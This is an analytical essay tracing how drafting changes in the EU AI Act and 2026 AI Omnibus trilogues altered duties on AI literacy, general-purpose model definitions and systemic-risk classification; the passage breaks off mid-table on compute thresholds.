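# How drafting changes shifted obligations in the EU's AI Act negotiations

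## How a trilogue works and how to read its drafts

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses, sets strict product requirements for "high-risk" systems (software that screens job applicants, for example), and puts separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those used in chatbots. It became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In July 2026 a second regulation, the AI Omnibus, amended it for the first time.

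Negotiators from three EU institutions settled the wording of both laws in closed meetings called trilogues. Many of their changes were small, such as a weaker verb, a few words cut from a definition, or an item moved from one list to another, but they increased or reduced what a company or authority was obliged to do. Enough of the drafts have been published or leaked that a reader can follow a single clause from the first proposal to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The drafts are unusual documents, and they are easier to read with some knowledge of the procedure that produced them.

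### Who proposes, who amends, who adopts

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then amend and adopt it. They legislate on an equal footing under Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as Del Monte explains in *Understanding trilogue* (2025). Neither can pass a law alone, so both must approve identical text. The treaty allows up to three readings, during which the text passes between them.

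Hardly any law needs all three readings. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament and Council agreed 89% of files at first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next. They do this through trilogues, informal negotiations in which Parliament and Council, with the Commission present, agree on one text before either formally adopts it. Article 294 does not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal contacts meant to speed up a procedure that critics found slow and prone to gridlock.

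Parliament and the Council each enter with a mandate, their own amended version of the Commission's proposal. The Council's first full mandate is called a "general approach". The member state that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all the governments. Spain held it in late 2023, Belgium in early 2024 and Cyprus in early 2026. Lead members from the responsible committees negotiate for Parliament. There are few political sessions, and officials do much of the drafting in technical meetings between those sessions. Everyone works from a four-column document, a table with one row per provision and columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's text, the Council's text and the draft agreement.

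A leaked note of 17 April 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows unusually clearly how a trilogue works. In three weeks of technical meetings, officials had agreed most rows of the Omnibus table and coloured them green. Some rows stayed yellow because their wording depended on bigger disputes. Five of those disputes went to the political session of 28 April. On each, the presidency asked the member states' ambassadors, who sit in the Permanent Representatives Committee, whether they would be "flexible". On the hardest, the treatment of AI built into regulated products, it offered four options, A to D. Option D, the largest concession, mentioned moving the EU's machinery law to a different section of an annex, and the final text did move it. A mandate is therefore less fixed than it sounds, because the presidency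 returns partway through to ask for more room to negotiate. Its written request is the nearest thing to a record of what the governments might give up.

After a deal, the ambassadors confirm the text and the presidency writes to Parliament, promising that the Council will approve it if Parliament adopts it as agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), dated 13 May, contains that promise for the Omnibus. Lawyers and linguists then tidy the wording, Parliament votes and the Council approves. Parliament could in theory still amend the text when it votes, but that would release the Council from its promise and reopen the whole deal.

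### Why the drafts stay hidden until late

The public can easily see the proposal, the mandates and the adopted law, but the fourth column, where negotiators draft the compromise, is much harder to see. The April note is marked "LIMITE", which restricts it to EU institutions and national governments. *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*, an article by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, describes an unpublished four-column document dated 15 April. The Council released its letter of 13 May, with the complete agreed text, under its own transparency rules a week after the negotiators had finished.

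The law supports more openness than this. In 2018, in *De Capitani v European Parliament*, the EU's General Court held that Parliament may not treat the fourth column as confidential by default. Five years later, the European Ombudsman still found maladministration in how Parliament had handled a request for a four-column document from the Digital Markets Act talks. (Extraeudem's *Trilogues* lists both decisions.) The answer to a request can also arrive after the talks have ended. An EU institution has fifteen working days to answer a request for documents and can extend that by fifteen more, while the Omnibus talks took less than six weeks from first session to deal.

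The best-known exception came on 22 January 2024, six weeks after the deal on the original Act, when Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor at the news site Euractiv, published the leaked 892-page four-column document. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in Parliament, shared a consolidated version of 258 pages. The secrecy had been a problem for national governments too. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported from Bertuzzi's account that they had received the text only the afternoon before the leak. Their experts were to discuss it that Wednesday, and their ambassadors were to adopt it on 2 February. Bertuzzi wrote that national delegates would have to concentrate on the key articles because there was no time to analyse the rest.

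### The two negotiations in dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its mandate |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal, after a deadlock in November |
| 22 January 2024 | The 892-page table leaks |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council, having both adopted the Act, sign it; it enters into force on 1 August |
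| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its mandate |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its mandate; first trilogue |
| 28 April 2026 | Second trilogue ends without a deal |
| 6–7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication; the Omnibus enters into force on 27 July |

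The second negotiation went quickly because the Omnibus had to become law before 2 August 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from that date. The April session broke down over the annex of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council's letter dates the deal to 6 May and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates it to 7 May, presumably because the talks ran past midnight.

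### Verbs, places and defined terms

Three kinds of change do most of the work in these drafts.

Changes to verbs are the most visible. In an EU law, "shall" creates a duty. "May" gives a permission or a power, so an authority that "may" act can also decline to. "Should" is used in recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble, and binds nobody. "Shall aim to" obliges someone to try, which makes a breach hard to show. Adverbs matter too. The Commission's 2025 proposal let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias "to the extent necessary". Parliament and the Council each added "strictly" before "necessary", and the final text keeps it. A developer now needs a stronger case to process data on, say, ethnicity or health.

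Where a sentence appears in a law can matter as much as its verb. Articles are binding, while recitals help courts and authorities interpret the articles but create no duty by themselves. Recital 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the Omnibus as published, says that the Commission and member states "should" help companies teach their staff about AI, including by "offering training opportunities". The matching article says that they "shall support and facilitate" those efforts, but its only specific requirement is that the Commission publish practical examples. A small firm can therefore cite the article to ask for the examples, but not to demand a course.

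Annexes are as binding as articles, and a law's place in an annex can determine which articles apply. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws. AI in products covered by Section A has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by Section B. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore removes direct duties from an industry even if the wording of those duties stays the same.

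Changes to defined terms can also affect duties set out elsewhere in the text. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus rewrote that definition so that a component has a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts. A narrower definition means fewer companies owe the duties attached to it, and someone who reads only the articles on duties will miss the change.

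### Delegated and implementing acts

A law cannot settle every detail, so it leaves some to the Commission. It can do this in two ways, and the choice determines who can stop the Commission later.

A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of the law, such as a list in an annex. Either Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing it. A committee of member-state officials supervises the Commission's use of implementing acts, and Parliament has no veto over them.

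Some product laws already contain AI requirements similar to the Act's. In the Omnibus negotiations, the presidency's package of 17 April proposed letting the Commission relieve product makers of the overlapping parts of the Act "through implementing acts". The agreed text and the published Article 2(13) require delegated acts instead, so Parliament gained a veto over every such decision.

Elsewhere the Omnibus removed implementing powers. The 2024 Act required the Commission to set a template for developers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Under the amended Act, the Commission instead publishes guidance with a voluntary template.

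### One clause from start to finish: AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act is short and applies to a very large number of organisations. Responsibility for meeting it changed twice in six months. The article concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty falls on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on "deployers", who use them professionally. An employer whose staff use a chatbot at work is a deployer.

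| Text | Who must act | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | "shall take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | "shall encourage" providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Council mandate, March 2026 | Commission and member states | "shall encourage", with "within their respective roles and responsibilities" added |
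| Parliament mandate, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | "shall take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy" |
| Agreed text, May 2026 | Providers and deployers | "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |

The 2024 wording, which Whittaker quotes in *AI literacy*, set employers a target. They had to aim at a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, and also among contractors and others who operated AI on their behalf. "To their best extent" softened this, and so did the authorities. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, told employers that they had no obligation to measure what their staff knew. The duty applied from 2 February 2025, with national enforcement to follow in August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Literacy* (2025). (Summaries can mislead here. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, paraphrased the article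 with "should", although the article itself had "shall".)

The Commission's proposal kept nearly all of these words, including "shall" and "a sufficient level", but changed the grammatical subject. The duty now fell on the Commission and the member states, and it was only a duty to encourage. An employer would have owed nothing under Article 4. Anyone who searched the draft for "shall" to check that the obligation was still there would have found the word and wrongly concluded that the obligation remained.

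The Council kept that structure. It added a reminder that companies with high-risk systems would still have separate training and competence duties under Articles 17 and 26, which applied to them anyway. It also asked the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, to recommend "non-binding common objectives" to the Commission and governments.

Parliament put the duty back on employers and made it lighter. Employers would have had to take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy, but Parliament specified that they need not guarantee any individual's level. The Commission would have had to issue guidance on how to comply.

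The agreed text follows Parliament on the main question of who owes the duty. It replaces "improvement" with "development", which perhaps makes it a little harder to argue that staff must end up measurably better than they started. It reduces the Commission's guidance to practical examples. It keeps the Board's recommendations from the Council's text but drops the word "non-binding". It also omits the Council's reminder about high-risk systems. This removes no duties, because those in Articles 17 and 26 never depended on the reminder.

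Under Article 4, employers currently have an AI literacy duty that A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls a "binding obligation of means", which means they must take suitable steps but don't have to achieve a particular result. According to *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the duty covers organisations of every size and sector and requires no standardised training, certificates or AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping records and warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. interface, a European think tank, found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires.

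The change from "ensure" to "support" weakens the 2024 duty less in practice than the wording suggests, because the old duty already required only best efforts and nobody had to test anyone. But the new text drops the standard of "sufficient" knowledge. Under the old text, an authority could at least argue that a workforce fell short of that standard and that the employer could have done more. Under the new text, it can ask whether the employer took measures and whether they suited the staff and the systems in use. The larger stake was whether employers would have a duty at all, and in March 2026 the Commission and the Council both wanted them to have none.

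That question was not among the five disputes that the presidency sent to the political session of 28 April, so officials seem to have settled it, at least in outline, in the technical meetings before 17 April.

The text changed slightly even after the deal. In the version of 13 May, the Board supports the Commission and governments in the promotion of literacy "required under paragraph 2", which binds the Commission and governments. The published law has "paragraph 1", which binds employers. The Council's mandate had also referred to paragraph 1, but its paragraph 1 bound public authorities. Perhaps the revisers meant "the literacy that paragraph 1 requires", which makes sense too, and the difference matters little. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes between trilogue and final text as "mainly technical", and this one fits that description, but it is a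 reason to quote the Official Journal rather than the deal.

### What the tables can prove

The Omnibus wording above comes largely from *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a 228-page four-column document time-stamped 8 May 2026, 20:07, and available on the website of vbw, a Bavarian business association. In the original layout, the negotiators strike through the words they delete. A plain-text copy loses the strikethrough, so deleted and new words run together. Parliament's version of Article 4, for example, becomes "toshall take measures to ensure a sufficient levelsupport the improvement of AI literacy". The first "to" and "ensure a sufficient level" were deleted, while "shall" and "support the improvement" are part of the text. A text search also finds "ensure a sufficient level" in the agreed column, although the negotiators struck it out there. Fused words such as "levelsupport" are a sign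 of this problem, and the wording can be checked against a clean version, such as the Council's letter for the deal or the Official Journal for the law. For the whole amended Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows additions in green and deletions in red.

The word "deleted" in the fourth column, which gives the agreed text, can also mislead. Parliament wanted a separate recital 22a saying that the Commission should have its compliance support ready in time. The fourth column marks that row "deleted", but the negotiators had merged it into recital 22, where the same sentence appears at the end.

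Read with those precautions, a series of drafts is good evidence of when words changed, and it can also correct later accounts. For example, A&O Shearman's June summary lists the ban on AI "nudifier" systems among provisions that were in no institution's mandate before the trilogue, but the presidency's note of 17 April refers to the "original Council text" on those prohibitions.

Many rows in the drafts also end with a "Text Origin" label, such as "Council Mandate" or "EP Mandate", that shows whose text the words came from. These labels are useful but imprecise. In one row of the new article on bias detection, the two mandates have identical wording, but the label credits only Parliament. The next row's label also credits Parliament, although the agreed text contains the word "strictly", which Parliament's version of that row lacked. The label for the core of Article 4 is "Auxiliary 1",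 which doesn't identify an institution. A note beside the article's title, "Commission to suggest drafting", makes it plausible that the Commission wrote the compromise but doesn't prove it.

Papers from inside the Council can help trace changes further, to individual governments. According to the chronology on Mondaq, the presidency circulated three compromise texts between January and March 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments and drafting suggestions from 21 member states on the second text. If a government's suggested phrase appears in the next draft, we know at least that the government had already requested it in writing.

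Drafts are poor evidence of why anyone wanted a change. Recital 8 gives reasons for the new Article 4: stakeholders had reported that strict obligations did not suit every company, and data showed a burden on smaller ones. But these are the reasons the negotiators agreed to print, and they seem to support abolishing the duty, as the Commission had proposed, more than the lighter duty the recital goes on to announce. A government's suggestions can also include a phrase from a company's position paper without any sign of its source. And if the Council accepted a binding Article 4 in return for something elsewhere in the package, the Article 4 rows would not show the trade.

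## The definitions: from "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The Act's duties on developers of the most capable models depend on four definitions in Article 3. Point 63 defines a "general-purpose AI model", point 64 "high-impact capabilities", point 65 "systemic risk" and point 66 a "general-purpose AI system". The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained none of them. Over the next three years, the drafters alternated between basing a company's duties on its product's intended purpose and basing them on what the product can do. The choice matters because a company can change the stated purpose by editing its terms of use.

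### A law built on "intended purpose"

The 2021 proposal imposed its strictest duties on AI systems according to their use. A program that sorts CVs would be high-risk because its provider intended it for recruitment. Suppliers of "pre-trained models" appeared only in a recital, among the third parties who "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the system's provider. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that a company building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

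A model that can write a poem and also rank job applicants fits badly into that scheme. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, responded by changing the definition of "intended purpose". Its partial compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added that general-purpose AI systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Because the high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose, this addition excluded general-purpose systems from them. The articles did not define these systems. A recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), only listed typical functions, such as translation and question answering.

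Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the result as an exclusion of all general-purpose systems from the Act. That was nearly true for the companies that made the systems, but the duties survived. Under a new Article 52a, anyone who put such a system to a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, became its legal provider. A small software firm that did this would have owed all of a provider's duties, even though it might not have known how the system worked internally.

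France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this in May. Its text deleted Article 52a and covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). A system's possible use now triggered duties, whatever the provider intended. The French draft (Council of the EU, 2022) also defined the term in Article 3 for the first time. The provider's intention was still part of the definition, because the recital described these systems as "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions".

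The Czech presidency then reworked the first paragraph of the main provision, Article 4b, in a September 2022 draft (Council of the EU, 2022), and the Council adopted its general approach that December. Article 4b extended certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses, but left the Commission to adapt those requirements by implementing act. Kutterer writes that this avoided a clash between governments with diverging views. A provider could still avoid the duty by excluding high-risk uses in its use policy.

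### Parliament's "foundation model"

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days before the Council adopted that position. Parliament's mandate followed in June 2023 and regulated "foundation models" instead, using a term that researchers at Stanford had coined in 2021. It defined a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The duties, in a new Article 28b, applied to the model before anyone built it into a system, and a developer could not have avoided them by adopting a use policy. But the definition depended partly on the model's training data and design, so a developer could have disputed whether it covered a particular model.

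Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) is convenient for comparing the two mandates with the proposal, but it needs some care because an AI tool, not the negotiators, wrote its "compromise" text.

### The compromise in four versions

Council drafts of the Act tend to share a title, so they are easiest to distinguish by date. The 28 November draft is titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The leaked 6 December draft is headed *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. The final compromise, which the presidency sent to the ambassadors on 26 January 2024, has the same title as the November draft (Council of the EU, 2024). The adopted definitions are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, inserted into the recital's text.

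| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the model | Many "distinctive tasks" | Adds "displays significant generality" | As on 6 December | As on 6 December |
| Research before release | Excludes "activities" | No exclusion | Excludes "AI models that are used" for it | Excludes such models |
| Systemic risk: harm to | "products, capital and services", society, national security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society | As on 6 December | As on 6 December |
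| Systemic risk: reach and harm | Reach not in the definition | "and" | "and" | "or" |
| Duties on general-purpose systems | Article Z | Only a bracketed reference to Article 28(2a) | Articles 28 and 63a | Articles 25 and 75 |

The Spanish presidency continued to define the model, as Parliament had, but dropped the term "foundation model". It called the new approach "technology-neutral", and the wording supports that description. Parliament's definition had required training on broad data. The 28 November draft mentions training data only as an example ("including when trained with a large amount of data"), so a model with the same abilities meets the definition even if its developer built it some other way. The draft also refers to what the model is "capable" of, rather than requiring that it be "designed for" generality.

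"Significant generality", added on 6 December, narrows the term slightly. It probably excludes a model that performs many tasks within one small field, though nobody defined "significant". The only measure of it is in a recital. In the 6 December draft, models with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) "can display" such generality, and in recital 98 of the adopted Act they "should be considered to display" it. OpenAI's GPT-2 had already passed this low threshold in 2019.

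The definition of a general-purpose *system* narrowed over the same eight days. In November such a system could be based on any "AI model", but in December it had to be based on a general-purpose one. A product that serves many purposes by combining several narrow models therefore no longer qualified.

### The exclusion for research

In the 28 November draft, the definition of a general-purpose AI model ended with a sentence that excluded research, development and prototyping before release. The 6 December draft dropped that sentence and added two obligations that could also apply before release. Providers of models with systemic risk now had to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. They also had to notify the Commission as soon as they knew that a model *would* meet the criteria, which could be during training.

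That draft covers only the chapter on models. Taken alone, it would have extended the rules to models still in development, but the January text has a separate exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development "prior to being placed on the market", which explicitly mentions models. If the negotiators had already agreed on that exemption by 6 December, the missing sentence made little difference. The drafts from before and after the deal do not show whether they had.

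The exclusion was back in the definition by 26 January, but it now covered *models* "used before release on the market" for research, development "and" prototyping, whereas the November version had excluded *activities*. The adopted Act changes "and" to "or", so any one of the three purposes is enough. It also replaces "release" with "placed on the market", which the Act defines as first supply on the EU market, so a launch only in the United States does not count.

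Even a developer's strongest model is not legally a general-purpose AI model while the developer uses it only for research before putting it on the market. This exclusion does not cover a model that the developer uses internally to run its customer service.

The adopted Act nevertheless kept both of the December additions, in Articles 52 and 55, and they are in tension with the exclusion. The duty to assess risks from development still makes sense if it begins when the model is marketed and covers its earlier development. The duty to notify is harder to reconcile with the exclusion, because it has a two-week limit and can begin before training ends, when the model is arguably still outside the definition.

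### Systemic risk: from capital to people

The wording of the November definition of systemic risk resembled single-market law. It covered serious harm to "products, capital and services" and to society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health. Eight days later, the definition listed public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

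This changed which risks a provider has to look for. Under the November text, discrimination by a model would have counted only if "society as a whole" was read broadly enough to include it, whereas the text now names fundamental rights explicitly. It no longer explicitly covers financial loss confined to companies, although a recital in the 6 December draft still mentioned "economic security". "National security" would probably have been removed anyway, since the Act doesn't affect the member states' powers over it.

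The standard of proof also changed, from "potential to cause serious negative impact" to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The new wording excluded remote possibilities, but it no longer required the harm to be "serious".

The December draft also added reach to the definition of systemic risk. In November, wide business use had been a separate ground for classifying a model as posing that risk. On 6 December the negotiators removed that ground and required the risk to have a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach, and" to have harmful effects. The January text kept the "and", but the adopted Act refers to a significant impact on the Union market "due to their reach, or due to" such effects.

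Two invented cases show how much "or" widens the definition. In the first, a developer licenses a model to six biotechnology firms, and the model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Under "and", the developer could argue that six customers are too few for any systemic risk, but under "or" that argument fails. In the second, half of Europe's businesses use one model for invoicing, and a flaw in it could stop payments for a week. Because the harm is mainly financial, the developer could deny under "and" that it fell within the listed effects. Under "or", the model's reach is enough, so the definition again covers some of the economic harm that was removed from the list on 6 December.

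The effect is limited because a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain". A model's popularity alone is not enough, since the Act defines "risk" as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Oddly, the second "due to" also makes harm one of the possible causes of a market impact, when it was previously a separate requirement. On a strict reading, a danger to public health counts only if it significantly affects the Union market, though a catastrophe probably would.

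The definition of systemic risk has little effect on which models enter the top tier. That depends mainly on a model's capabilities, which the Act presumes are high enough above a certain amount of training computation. The definition determines which risks the provider has to assess, and it matters when a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria. The word "or" rules out the easiest version of that argument, that the model has few users. The change is therefore modest, and it mostly affects developers of powerful models for specialised customers.

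It also came very late, after the text of 26 January, which was final subject to revision by the lawyer-linguists. The adopted sentence also replaces "its reach" with "their reach" and "internal market" with "Union market", which look like corrections the lawyer-linguists would make. The "or" may also be theirs, in which case a language correction changed the substance of the definition. Recital 111 treats capabilities "or" reach as grounds for considering that a model presents systemic risk, and they may have wanted the definition to match.

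No draft fixed a circularity in the definitions, which Kutterer calls tautological. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are those "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Kutterer tests this on the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 in 2023, from disinformation to weapons proliferation, most of which had already been identified in smaller, earlier models. If "specific to" means "found only in", most of the listed risks would not count as systemic, and Kutterer expects the ambiguity to encourage providers to contest their classification. A looser reading, which includes risks that advanced capabilities make substantially worse, works better. A recital in the December draft supports this reading by describing systemic risks as increasing with capabilities.

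### What became of Article Z

After the negotiators had made the model the main object of regulation, the 28 November draft kept the Council's duty on *systems* as Article Z. The article applied to providers of general-purpose systems that deployers could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. These providers had to name the high-risk uses in their instructions and make the system comply with the high-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission in an implementing act. The maker of a chatbot that recruiters could use to rank applicants would have had these duties even if it had never marketed the chatbot for hiring.

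The drafters had also noticed that providers could avoid obligations through their use policies. In a footnote, they called for a recital under which a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses would be expected to add "proper technical means" to prevent them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

Article Z is missing from the 6 December draft. Negotiators probably moved part of it to Article 28, since its heading in the November draft suggested merging the two and the December draft refers in brackets to an Article 28(2a). The presidency summarises the remaining provisions in the January text. Article 28 requires providers of general-purpose systems to give information to companies that build high-risk systems on them, and Article 63a covers cooperation between authorities. The summary does not mention adapted requirements or an implementing act for them.

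These articles became Articles 25 and 75 of the adopted Act. The pieces of Article Z ended up as follows:

- **Information.** Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a system or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This covers suppliers generally, not just those of general-purpose systems.
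- **Responsibility for high-risk use.** Under Article 25(1), a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider must help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.
- **Systems usable for a high-risk purpose.** Article 75(2) still refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". But there the phrase tells national authorities when to cooperate with the AI Office, namely when they have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules.

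No article in the final Act keeps the Council's central idea, that the maker of a many-purpose system should meet high-risk standards in advance. The new model duties don't replace it, because they mostly concern documentation and systemic risk rather than matters such as human oversight of a hiring decision. A trace of the idea remains in recital 85, under which providers of general-purpose systems "should" cooperate closely with providers of high-risk ones, much as in the French recital of May 2022. Article 25(1) resembles the Slovenian Article 52a even more closely, since responsibility again passes to whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose. A provider can also once again limit its obligations with a sentence in its terms, without any technical means of enforcing it.

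Article 75(2) is also weaker than it looks, because a general chatbot with no stated high-risk purpose may not be subject to the high-risk requirements, which would leave an authority little to enforce. The Council of the EU (2026) listed Article 75 among the disputes still open in April 2026, but that dispute concerned who supervises a system when one company makes both the system and its underlying model.

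The split between model and system is also difficult to apply because the Act never defines "AI model". Point 63 only specifies which AI models are general-purpose. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, many of which described a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this proposal, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests belongs to the system, even if the model's developer wrote it. It is then debatable whether the filter counts towards a model provider's duties.

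### Regulating a technology or its uses

The Slovenian text most clearly expresses one side of a dispute that lasted throughout the negotiations. This side held that harm comes from uses, so the law should regulate uses, and that a definition based on capability burdens developers whose models nobody has used for a dangerous purpose. France, Germany and Italy took much the same position in their non-paper of November 2023. Kutterer does not share this position but makes a point that supports it. A company that builds a high-risk system on a narrow model gets no documentation comparable to what the Act guarantees for general-purpose models. Since biased training data is a problem in both kinds of model, the Act's distinction is to that extent based on technology rather than risk.

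On the other side, Kutterer argues that systemic risks are by nature not tied to one application, so a law that regulated only applications would miss them. The information duties also continue the cooperation that the 2021 proposal expected from suppliers, and they bind a few companies for the benefit of everyone who builds on their models. Kutterer concludes that the Act expanded its categories of risk without abandoning the risk-based approach. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* likewise finds that the Commission's pyramid of risk levels remains, and places systemic risk just under the "high risk" level.

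Rules on uses are enough if a company that buys access to a model can find and repair the model's faults. Otherwise, they impose duties on a company that can't perform them, which was the weakness of Article 52a. The critics are right about point 63, because a model meets that definition regardless of how anyone uses it. Their case against point 65 is weaker, because that definition includes foreseeable harm to people. They largely won on high-risk systems, because without Article Z the maker of a general-purpose system can usually wait until someone else gives it a high-risk purpose.

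## Which models count as posing systemic risk

Articles 51 and 52 determine which providers must look for the dangers covered by the definition of systemic risk. Because these providers have duties that other developers do not, negotiators argued through the autumn of 2023 about which models to include and changed the criteria more than once. The adopted version combines a numerical threshold that developers can check themselves with a discretionary power for the Commission to designate models.

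### The tiers of October and November 2023

In a note of 17 October 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU proposed three sets of obligations. The first covered all foundation models. The second covered "very capable" foundation models, which would outperform the best models of the time and might have abilities that nobody fully understood yet. The third covered general-purpose systems used "at scale", meaning by 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, marking them as provisional, and match the user thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

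The presidency conceded that there was no reliable way to measure whether a model was "very capable". It proposed using the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training as a proxy. The threshold would match the level of the best models expected in 2024 or 2025, but the presidency gave no figure. Above the threshold, the law would presume a model very capable, and its developer would have to notify the planned AI Office but could contest the presumption in the same notification. In exceptional cases, the Office could add a model below the threshold, notably if scientists had flagged it. The note already contained most of the mechanism that was later adopted, but not the FLOP figure.

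In October the presidency suggested also counting the high-risk applications that other companies had built on a model, but this idea was dropped. It would have required every provider of a high-risk system to name the underlying model when registering. The count would have measured how far risky uses depended on a model, whereas a count of business customers gives a bakery the same weight as a hospital.

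Companies immediately objected to numerical thresholds. Google (2023) called thresholds based on computing, training data or users "unsuitable" and wanted the "at scale" tier dropped. A month later, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". The most detailed objection is in *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement the European AI Forum signed with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. The signatories saw no correlation between the computing used in training and capabilities beyond a model's size, and predicted that a fixed metric would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent.

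The first of these claims goes too far, because more computing has generally produced more capability among models of the same generation, even if the relation is loose. The prediction about updating was right. But the Forum's own alternative had a larger gap. It would have required every closed model to undergo attacks by outside testers and exempted any model from further duties if its developer published it with enough documentation, regardless of how powerful the model was in either case.

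In early November the presidency turned the outline into a first legal draft, in which the top tier became "high-impact" foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes the dispute that followed over who should choose the criteria. The Council wanted the Commission to set them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. On 8 November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, circulated their first proposed criteria, which were reportedly training data size, number of parameters, computing used and benchmark performance.

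The talks stalled the following day because France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. On 19 November the Commission proposed a text that kept the tiers and measured systemic risk, at least initially, by computing power.

### Two versions of the rule, eight days apart

| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the criteria combine | Not stated | "any of the following criteria" | "any of the following conditions" |
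| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, counted cumulatively | As on 6 December |
| 10,000 business users | A presumption in the classification article | One factor in Annex YY | One factor in Annex XIII |
| Changing the threshold | Commission "is empowered", by implementing act | Commission "is empowered", by delegated act | Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, when necessary |

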